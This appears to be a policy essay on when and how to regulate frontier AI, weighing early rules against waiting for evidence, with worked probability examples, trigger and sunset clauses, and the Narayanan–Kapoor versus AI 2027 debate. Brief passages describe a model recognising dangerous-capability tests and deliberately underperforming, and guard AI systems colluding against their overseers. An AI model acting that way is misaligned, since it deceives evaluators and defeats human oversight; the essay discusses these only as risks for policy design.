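Suppose a neutral expert has an 80 per cent chance of endorsing a rule if it is needed and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The expert's endorsement then multiplies the odds that the rule is needed by four. A company that would profit from the rule might have an 80 per cent chance of endorsing it if it is needed and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't, so its endorsement multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. The company's endorsement is much weaker evidence than the expert's, but it still doesn't count against the claim that the rule is needed.

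Unlike testimony, an argument has steps that other people can check. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found serious flaws in widely used software, and the owners of that software can check this claim. Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation entrenches incumbents, which anyone can test by listing the companies a bill covers and what they would have to pay. Readers can use a party's financial motive to decide what to check first. For Anthropic, that is the thresholds and any test its own models already pass, and for an investor in start-ups, it is the estimated cost of compliance.

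People are more believable when they speak against their own interest. Anthropic and OpenAI both oppose blanket legal immunity for companies that follow safety rules, although immunity would save them money. Anthropic's share prospectus, which Basu cites, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this isn't necessarily a sign of candour. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include even risks they think remote.

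## Is it better to regulate early or to wait for evidence?

Even people who trust a regulator's motives can disagree about when it should act. If Congress writes a rule in 2027 for dangers it expects in 2032, it has to guess what those dangers will look like. If it waits until 2032, it will know much more, but the harm may already have happened, and companies and their customers may have come to depend on the technology as it is.

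### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. One of his examples, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, is the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the problems, but so much depends on the car that changing it is slow and expensive.

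Part of the difficulty is political. Parson (2016) explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people who profit from a technology will defend it, and that their number grows as it spreads. This had begun to happen with frontier AI by 2026. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product when the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5, and industry-backed groups spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections.

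Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers who cite the dilemma ignore them. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, to keep several options open, and to be wary of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, has most of those features. The same advice applies to laws. A rule is safer to adopt early if officials will soon find out whether it works and can easily change it.

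Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had said such predictions were impossible early on, but Croy thinks people are seldom completely ignorant and can usually predict some things better than others. That describes AI in 2026 fairly well. Nobody can predict how a superintelligence would affect the economy, but testers have already measured how well models break into computers.

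### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies without first getting official approval. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he writes that innovation should be "innocent until proven guilty". He wants policy to respond to evidence of concrete harm rather than worst-case hypotheticals, and thinks such rules are almost always better than controls imposed in advance.

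Thierer's main argument in *Permissionless Innovation* is that people learn by trial and error, so requiring them to get permission first will lead to fewer and worse products, higher prices and slower growth. These losses are easy to overlook because people don't miss products that were never made.

Thierer also rejects the lesson many scholars take from Collingridge, that new technologies should be controlled early. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he complains that these scholars rarely explain in any detail how early control would work. He expects society to adapt and "muddle through", as it has before. Law usually lags behind technology, so he favours "soft law", such as voluntary standards, which people can revise quickly.

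Some history supports waiting for evidence. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock (2026), who recount this in *Radical Optionality*, think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up much better. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that more often than not "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification."

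Permissionless innovation allows some regulation. Thierer told the interviewer Jared Meyer that he would make an exception when there was a compelling case that an invention would cause serious harm. In his *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, should oversee the safety of frontier models, and that Congress could give it more authority and money. He was also open to light federal transparency rules. He is therefore closer to many supporters of oversight on the first steps than his slogan suggests, though he wanted Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models.

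The harder disagreement is over what counts as a compelling case. Trial and error works when people survive the errors, but if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the first conclusive evidence might be an epidemic. Anyone who insisted on seeing harm first would be waiting for what the rule was meant to prevent. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private citizens buy freely while the government waited to see what happened. They suspect that people who want no regulation at all tacitly assume AI will never become that powerful.

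### The case for precaution

The precautionary principle has several versions. The strictest forbids a risky activity until someone proves it is safe. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Some scholars would apply the principle only to catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, arguing that even a small chance of extinction outweighs a large but finite benefit.

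Something like the strict form reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

Advocates of precaution reply that waiting also harms people. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that companies keep putting AI into high-stakes work, where people may notice a fault only after it has done significant harm. The paper argues for early rules that change as evidence comes in. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, whom Thierer quotes, thinks managing a technology early is "certainly better" than waiting until it is entrenched or something major has gone wrong.

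The best evidence for precaution comes from aviation and nuclear power. Parson notes that nobody can fully calculate how an airliner or a reactor might fail, because the systems are complicated and serious accidents are rare. Engineers and regulators compensated by adding layers of protection to equipment, procedures and training, so a single failure seldom becomes a disaster. American commercial nuclear power has had one large accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and Parson reports zero projected deaths from it.

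Critics of precaution draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. Winter and Bullock think its overregulation has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. Parson's figures are consistent with this. He cites an estimate that American coal power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone, while the Chernobyl disaster may eventually kill about 4,000. Strict rules could have made reactors safe but too expensive to replace coal. A regulator who counted only reactor accidents would have missed the larger number of deaths from coal. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting accidents and ignoring patients whom a delayed model would have helped to cure.

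Scientists have sometimes paused dangerous research while they assessed it. In the 1970s, biologists halted some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and later resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. Parson tentatively counts this as a success, but admits that humanity may just have been lucky. The pause was easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be. The biologists belonged to a small community and relied heavily on public money, whereas frontier AI developers compete for private investment.

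Parson finds that governments control risks best when people already understand how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new. By that standard, AI-assisted hacking is a good subject for early rules, because people have been defending computers for decades. Loss of control over AI is a harder subject, because experts still disagree about how it would happen. But it might also be irreversible, which is the strongest argument for acting early, even though lawmakers understand this danger least. Winter and Bullock accept the case for avoiding irreversible catastrophes but doubt that it settles what to do about AI, because authoritarian countries might continue developing it if democracies stopped, and a powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

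### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and let *m* be the median, the number of years within which it has an even chance of arriving. The chance that it has still not come then halves every *m* years. If a rule takes *L* years to take effect, the chance that transformative AI comes first is

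1 − 2^(−*L*/*m*)

If a rule takes lawmakers three years to complete, waiting two years to start raises *L*, the number of years from now until the rule is in place, from 3 to 5.

| Median wait for transformative AI (*m*) | Chance the rule is late if lawmakers start now | Chance it is late if they start in two years | Extra harm the later rule must avert to be worth the wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
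| 3 years | 50% | 69% | 59% |
| 10 years | 19% | 29% | 15% |
| 30 years | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Waiting for evidence is better only if the improvement in the rule averts more expected harm than the delay adds. The harm added by delay is the increased chance that the rule comes too late, multiplied by the harm it would have averted. Suppose an early rule would avert $100 billion of harm if it came in time. If the median forecast for transformative AI is ten years away, waiting two years makes the rule about 10 percentage points more likely to be late, which adds roughly $10 billion in expected harm. To make up for that, the later rule would have to avert about $115 billion if it came in time, or 15 per cent more than the early one.

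The table's last column comes from 2^(*d*/*m*), where *d* is the length of the wait, so it does not depend on how slow the legislature is. Two years of evidence could easily make a rule 5 per cent better, and quite possibly 15 per cent. A 59 per cent improvement is a lot to expect, though it could happen if the early rule targeted the wrong danger.

If the median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is one year from now, a rule that takes three years to enact has an 88 per cent chance of being late, even if lawmakers start today. Someone who believes that estimate should look for something faster than an ordinary statute.

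Few forecasters think the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant. Someone who thinks it is almost impossible before 2035 but likely by 2045 can wait two years at very little risk. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think the most important milestones will probably come in 2027, so by their forecast almost any rule that takes three years to put in place would come too late.

*L* also includes the time it takes to win the vote. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law the new Congress passes will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If supporters of a strict three-year law hold out for his successor, the total delay will be roughly five years, so a weaker bill that he would sign might protect people better.

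A simulation in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) also supports acting early. Starting regulation a year sooner cut the simulated burden on society by 64 per cent, while implementing the rules faster cut it by 30 per cent. But the model is built so that the starting date matters about twice as much as the speed of implementation, so the result reflects that assumption more than it provides evidence for acting early.

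In the example, if the yearly chance stays the same and lawmakers always expect to learn as much in the next two years as they did in the last two, the calculation that favours waiting today will also favour it in 2028 and 2030. Anyone who recommends waiting should therefore say what evidence would persuade them to stop waiting.

### What the example leaves out

Governments can act faster than the example assumes. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline without any new law. If officials can use such a power within a month, the chance that transformative AI arrives first is about 2 per cent, even with a median arrival time of three years. But they may use it badly. According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the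 escalation of government intervention, regardless of what their readers thought of Anthropic's strategy on regulation.

The formula also gives a late rule no value. Many harms build up gradually, and a rule against AI-assisted fraud would still be useful after the first wave. If a late rule averted half as much harm as one adopted on time, the expected harm from waiting would be half what the formula gives.

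Bad rules can last a long time, which strengthens the case for waiting. If an early rule wastes $2 billion a year and Congress takes ten years to fix it, the total waste is $20 billion, more than the $10 billion that acting early saved in the example with a ten-year median. The waste would matter much less if the rule might prevent a catastrophe costing trillions.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare hasty rules to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They argue that the federal government adds to this "regulatory debt" when it stretches laws written for other industries and purposes instead of passing suitable new ones. Waiting to legislate can therefore increase the debt, because officials who lack a suitable law may use an unsuitable one, as they did with export controls.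 Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rebuild the system around a new expert agency.

Some dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking, will arrive before transformative AI. For a rule about hacking, *m* should be the median wait for that danger, which may already be close to zero. So even someone who expects transformative AI in thirty years can't use the bottom row of the table to justify postponing the rule.

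### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock wrote the essay behind the Institute for Law & AI's proposal of "radical optionality", which is to build the ability to regulate now and hold back heavy regulation until it is clearly needed. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to govern it.
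- A technology that important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide that oversight, so they cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

A preview of *Radical Optionality* listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The paper omits it, so people who expect more harm than good can also accept the argument.

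Most of their measures give the government information or expertise. They want companies to report confidentially to a federal office, in addition to making the disclosures that states already require. They estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would add outside audits and protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken the law. They would establish CAISI permanently in law and increase its funding, noting that its British counterpart has roughly ten times as much. The government would write security standards to protect model weights from theft, and could require them in federal contracts. It could also recruit a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies. Congress would leave state laws alone until it had decided what should replace them.

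The plan is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless is still worth its cost if it has a 5 per cent chance of improving humanity's most important transition. This argument works for money, which governments have in large amounts, but Croy's objection still applies to scarcer resources. Few people understand both frontier models and biological weapons, so a government that hires one for an office that turns out to be useless takes that person away from other safety work.

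#### Does it suit the industry?

A plan that requires little of companies today is convenient for them, a concern that came up when Bullock appeared on the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. Winter and Bullock say openly that their measures would impose only negligible burdens, and several leading companies support some of them. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark of Anthropic agreed with all their recommendations.

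Winter and Bullock answer that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway, because the measures could pass soon, and can keep campaigning for more. That is a good answer if Congress is willing to return to the subject, but it may not be. Winter and Bullock themselves note, in arguing against overriding state laws too soon, that only 27 federal bills became law in 2023. A modest AI law could use up Congress's interest for years and leave well-informed officials with no power to act on what they know.

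#### Could governments abuse the new powers?

Winter and Bullock also discuss the opposite worry, that a government with better tools will be tempted to use them too soon or against its enemies. They reply that reporting rules and expert staff do not lend themselves to abuse. Because of this worry, they left out any large expansion of emergency powers. They also suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

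Clark was less reassured. He warned that a motivated government can usually turn a power into something more forceful than its drafters intended. For example, officials used an export rule to issue the letter that shut down Anthropic's models. Bullock (2026) conceded in July that he could not rule out abuse. One reader replied that the Supreme Court had just let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which would make it harder to build an independent expert staff. If that is right, Congress cannot protect the new capacity from politics just by putting it in an agency. It would also have to limit what officials may do with the information they collect.

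#### Is there enough time?

Preparation also takes time. If a government needs three years to hire staff and develop tests, and the median forecast for transformative AI is three years away, the government has an even chance of being too late. Radical optionality is therefore better suited to uncertain timelines than to confident predictions of short ones. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger regulation may be necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

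### Laws with a trigger

A legislature can pass a law now that takes effect only when a stated event happens. Winter and Bullock suggest such "if-then" rules as one way to make AI law more flexible and less likely to go out of date. These rules can also save time. Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2025 requiring outside tests of any model that could find serious flaws in every major operating system. The requirement would have taken effect in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could do this, and Congress would not have needed months to debate it first.

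The trigger for a rule has to come well before the danger. If officials need three months to confirm that a model has reached the trigger, and companies need three more to comply, the trigger must come at least six months before the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has estimated that AI will be able to replace a company's programmers about a year before superintelligence arrives. If he is right, a rule triggered by AI's ability to replace programmers could be in force six months before superintelligence, but a rule triggered by superintelligence itself would take effect too late to be useful.

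With a trigger, people with different timelines don't have to agree on a date. But if the triggering event is twenty years away, the government has to keep the tests up to date and the staff in practice until then, which is hard in an office that never uses its main power.

Lawmakers could tie the trigger for regulation to a technique, such as letting a model rewrite its own code, or to what a model can do. Matthijs Maas, who writes on AI governance, prefers to focus on capabilities. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of his work, he is sceptical of banning techniques because they have both good and bad uses or do not correspond neatly to a particular harm. Developers also change techniques often, so a rule about one technique could soon apply to no one.

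### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This protects against an early rule that turns out to be useless, since opponents don't have to assemble a majority to repeal it. A trigger protects against regulating too late.

The drawback is that a good law can expire as easily as a bad one. By the formula from the worked example, a law that starts today and expires in three years has a 2^(−3/*m*) chance of ending before transformative AI arrives, which is 50 per cent if the median *m* is three years and 81 per cent if it is ten. A person who wants the law mainly for transformative AI would then be relying on Congress to renew it.

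Congress does not always renew laws on their merits. In 1994 it banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse in 2004, when gun politics had changed. After the attacks of September 2001, it granted several temporary surveillance powers, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A sunset clause forces a vote, but the vote may depend more on who holds power that year than on how well the law has worked.

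Expiry dates suit rules whose value is doubtful or that grow more burdensome over time, such as a fixed cap on research computing. They suit reporting systems less well, because if those lapse, officials lose records that would help them decide whether to renew other rules. Lawmakers could also combine expiry dates with capability triggers, so that a strict rule begins when a model reaches a stated ability and ends two years later unless Congress extends it.

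### Who defines and detects the trigger?

The legislature has to decide which risks to address, because choosing which risks to accept is a political decision. But it is usually bad at writing the technical test for which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its highly capable R1. If the bill had become law, California would have had to pass another law to change the threshold.

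An agency could have updated the definition much faster. But Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to SB 1047 to assure start-ups that the law would never cover them, and an agency free to change the threshold could not give that assurance. The Supreme Court has also limited how much rule-making Congress can delegate to agencies. A reasonable division would have the legislature specify the dangerous ability and the resulting duty, and let an agency revise the test for that ability after public comment.

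Small differences in wording can decide whether a rule takes effect. Suppose a rule imposed a waiting period once AI did half of a company's research. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, but it did at least large chunks of the work in about 90 per cent of cases. The waiting period would already have begun if the rule counted research where AI did large chunks of the work, but not if it counted only research that AI led.

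The developer will usually be first to know that a model has reached the trigger, and it has a strong reason not to acknowledge it. Economists whose work Clark describes suggest that AI companies could measure and publish how much of their research is automated, as an early warning of rapid growth. Publication would help, but a company might understate its figure to stay below 50 per cent if it knew a burdensome duty began there. An embedded evaluator could check the figure against the company's records, which an outsider with access only to the finished model could not do.

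Repeating tests for dangerous abilities helps less if a model can recognise the tests and deliberately do badly. Suppose officials test a model every month, and each test has a 60 per cent chance of revealing an ability the model has. If the tests were independent, the chance of missing the ability three times in a row would be only about 6 per cent. But a model that recognises tests could hide the ability in all three, so officials would also need records of its everyday work.

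Someone also has to declare that the trigger has been met, and the law should say what happens while people dispute that declaration. A company can delay the duty for years in court if it starts only after every appeal. But if any evaluator's alarm starts the duty immediately, one mistaken test could stop a product that millions of people use. Congress could let a licensed evaluator's finding start the duty for 60 days, during which the agency would have to confirm or reverse the finding and publish its reasons.

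## Which measures depend on short timelines, and which do not?

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still support the same law if it has a trigger. Most of the measures under discussion have no trigger, so their value depends on the arrival date. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each measure would protect against severe harm, assuming governments start in 2027.

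| Measure | Transformative AI within about 3 years | In about 10 years | After several decades | Cost if the forecast is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Low to medium: little time to act on what officials learn | High: time for several better laws | Medium: definitions go out of date | Small: paperwork |
| Embedded evaluators | High: they can start within weeks | High | Medium: mostly for hacking and security | Small: staff time, some risk of leaks |
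| Licensed audits | Low: the first reports come too late | High | Medium to high | Medium: fees, and experts taken from other work |
| Emergency power to stop a model | High, if officials recognise the danger | High | Medium: mostly for hacking | Small if officials seldom use it, large if they abuse it |
| Approval before every release | Uncertain: officials are inexperienced, and internal models escape review | Medium to high | Low to medium | Large: delayed products, less competition |
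| Waiting period | Medium: a few months' delay | Low at first, higher once AI does the research | Close to none | Small |
| Compute cap or full pause | Anything from very high to close to none, depending on how hard alignment is | Low if it starts now | Negative | Very large |
| Liability | Low: courts are too slow | Medium | High | Small to medium: companies hold back some useful models |
| Freedom for states to regulate | High, unless federal rules are strong | Medium | Medium | Medium: rules may conflict |
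| Government expertise and reserve powers | Medium: only what an agency can build in time | Very high | Medium: skills fade without use | Small: money and scarce staff |
| Stronger defences throughout society | High against hacking, low where defences take years | High | High | Very small: most defences also work against threats without AI |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from how soon each measure can take effect. Embedded evaluators and licensed auditors would look at many of the same records, but evaluators can start almost immediately, while the FRONTIER Act's first assessments might not happen until the end of 2029. That delay hardly matters to someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s. Liability works better if transformative AI takes longer to arrive, because courts learn from each accident.

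The last column depends partly on whether a measure weakens automatically if the forecast is wrong. A waiting period weakens if AI contributes little to research, but a compute cap does not. Requiring approval before release keeps delaying harmless models every year the danger does not appear.

A simple calculation shows how confident someone needs to be in a short timeline before supporting a measure. Let *B* be what the measure gains if the timeline is short, and *C* what it loses if the timeline is long. The measure is worth having if the chance of a short timeline is above

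*C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a compute cap would avert $2 trillion of expected harm on a short timeline and waste $300 billion on a long one. The cap is then worthwhile only if the chance of a short timeline is above 13 per cent. If embedded evaluators would avert $50 billion and waste $100 million, the chance only has to be above 0.2 per cent. Someone whose estimate falls from 20 to 10 per cent should therefore drop the cap and keep the evaluators. People who agree about the date may still disagree enormously about how much harm each measure would avert.

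### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into the bottom two rows of the table, only partly because they expect a slow timeline. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that companies, banks, hospitals and laws stand between a new ability and its effects, and that each gives someone a chance to prevent harm. They worry less about how fast models improve, even by improving themselves, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

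#### Reducing uncertainty

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has a comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe, so estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more, and so do the cost-benefit calculations that use them.

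Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor favour funding similar research on AI, especially on how it causes harm in actual use, and systems that monitor those harms.

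Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect evidence, which may itself require rules, such as compulsory incident reports. Their position differs from refusing to regulate until someone proves harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises that refusal and quotes Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

#### Building resilience

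The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It covers four kinds of policy:

- Governments would protect democratic institutions and civil society, which AI may weaken.
- They would build what any defence needs, such as technical and policy skills.
- They would adopt measures that help however AI develops.
- They would also take some steps that make sense mainly if people stay in control of AI.

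One reason to prefer general defences is that people predict technology better than they predict its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, forecast the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but he has conceded that his predictions about society mostly were not. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened on any scale by 2025. Few foresaw that chatbots that flatter their users might worsen delusions, and a government that had prepared only for election manipulation would not have been ready for that harm.

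#### Avoiding drastic restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turned out to be controllable. If a licensing law left only three companies able to build advanced models, those companies and the officials who license them would gain power over everyone else, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect a large part of the economy at once. In slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan adds that keeping AI in few hands makes shocks more sudden, because society has had less practice with the technology. He and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

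They developed this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had praised their account of AI's slow economic effects. But he thought that dangers unknown even to developers might justify stopping companies from selling some models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that three features make an intervention "extraordinary", and that each additional one calls for a stronger justification:

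- It restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a milder remedy exists.
- It burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products.
- It relies on emergency or executive power and bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

All three objections apply to some degree to the Commerce Department's order a month later against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The danger was in dispute, Anthropic bore the burden for what attackers might do, and officials acted by letter without public comment. The third objection would be much weaker if Congress passed an emergency power with clear limits and judicial review. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves regard export controls on chips as modest, and voluntary testing before release as milder than most proposals, since it can give defenders time to prepare.

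Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to keep a dangerous technology in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the techniques for building AI are well known, and openly available models trail the best ones by months. A government determined to stop the spread of AI would have to restrict open weights, then online access to capable models, and perhaps where researchers could work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance at which of these steps they would stop.

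They point to earlier government overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information online. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. They admit that Americans have accepted other expansions of state power, such as the growth of federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

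The contrast with uranium is overstated. Training the next frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so chip controls can slow a rival trying to build a better model. But they do little to stop a criminal from running a model that someone has already published.

Their best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Governments left computers and the internet open, and software companies learned to test their products automatically, pay outsiders to report flaws, and release fixes faster. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders have gained more from these tools than attackers have, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems.

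For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would fund similar testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic genes, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. They concede that the earlier transition was painful, that government action might have reduced the damage, and that limiting access to the newest models may help for a short time.

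They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. Building resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. This is a weakness in their proposal, because a government that struggles with ordinary policy may not deliver resilience either. They reply that if governments don't invest now, events will force them into harsher, less effective measures.

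### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and other controls are useful while AI is about as capable as people, but expects them to fail later. Its 2025 reply contrasts ordinary computer security with espionage. A company can safely assume that its spam filter is not plotting against it, but an intelligence agency also has to check whether its own officers are working for the enemy, which good password practice cannot reveal. Adding more AI systems to guard a country does not make it safer if those systems may themselves be disloyal. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.

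The project also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about its likelihood too. On Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to prepare for AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of how that might happen either.

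The project uses early March 2020 as its historical example. Some observers extrapolated from the spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The project accuses the second group of treating uncertainty as evidence of safety.

On concentrated power, the project says that hardly anyone wants to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. The restrictions it has in mind would apply to those companies or to governments, and might even help open developers compete. It also doubts that spreading a technology widely makes a crisis easier to manage. For example, a government can cut off a terrorist group's money more easily when there are a few large banks than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies.

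The COVID-19 example is a good argument against ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure. It gives less support to restricting AI in particular, since preparations such as stockpiling masks and building hospital capacity would also have been sensible in early 2020, and Narayanan and Kapoor's measures are preparations too. The remaining disagreement is about whether any outside defence would work against a misaligned AI more capable than the people and machines guarding against it.

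### Can defences come in time?

Even against human attackers, resilience fails if the defence arrives after the attack. The period of exposure, in months, is roughly

*D* − *H* − *R*

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *D* is the time a defence takes to build, *H* is the head start defenders get by beginning before the dangerous ability exists, and *R* is how long restricted access keeps the ability from attackers.

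Suppose a programme to repair hospital software takes 12 months. If it starts 6 months early and a developer provides another 4 by limiting access to its new model, hospitals are exposed for 2 months. A national system for detecting new pathogens might take 48 months, so the same head start and restriction would leave the country exposed for 38.

In the hospital example, a few months of restriction remove most of the exposure, so restriction and resilience work together, but in the pathogen example a few months make little difference. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nonproliferation can gain only a few months, work on slow defences has to start long before anyone sees the danger. Starting a month earlier helps as much as a month of restriction, without stopping anyone from using a model.

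Rapid AI progress shortens the head start and may also bring the next danger before defenders have dealt with the last. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between tools that help a country develop nuclear weapons and tools that inspectors use to detect the attempt. Very large investments in detection cut the risk substantially when the weapon-building tools improved at a moderate rate, but with transformative AI, extra investment achieved less and less. General-purpose AI spreads cheaply on ordinary computers, while detectors improve in expensive steps, so delays in detection become dangerous.

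Those simulations cover one field, and defenders may do better in others. A software company can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its code before attackers get to them, but a hospital with old machines that nobody can update benefits much less. A short timeline is therefore a reason to start the slowest defences first, and to restrict access to new models where a few months would let defenders finish.

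### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, a workshop brought people from both camps together to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and they found surprisingly few. In November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

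Their long-term forecasts were far apart. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Yet all five supported these policies:

- Developers would have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their models are safe.
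- Independent auditors would test models during training and again at the end.
- The law would protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers better.
- Governments would hire people who can follow the technology and test models.
- AI would not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, on its own.

They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never rely on alignment alone. More surprisingly, the *AI 2027* forecasters accepted that spreading AI products through the economy was generally good, partly because defenders would learn to use them.

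The *AI 2027* forecasters broadly accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI was close. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within ten years, things "would not be normal at all".

Not all their shared predictions have held up well. They thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but ten months after they made that prediction, OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This does not undermine their five proposed policies, because none of them depended on slow progress.

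#### Secrecy and closed loops

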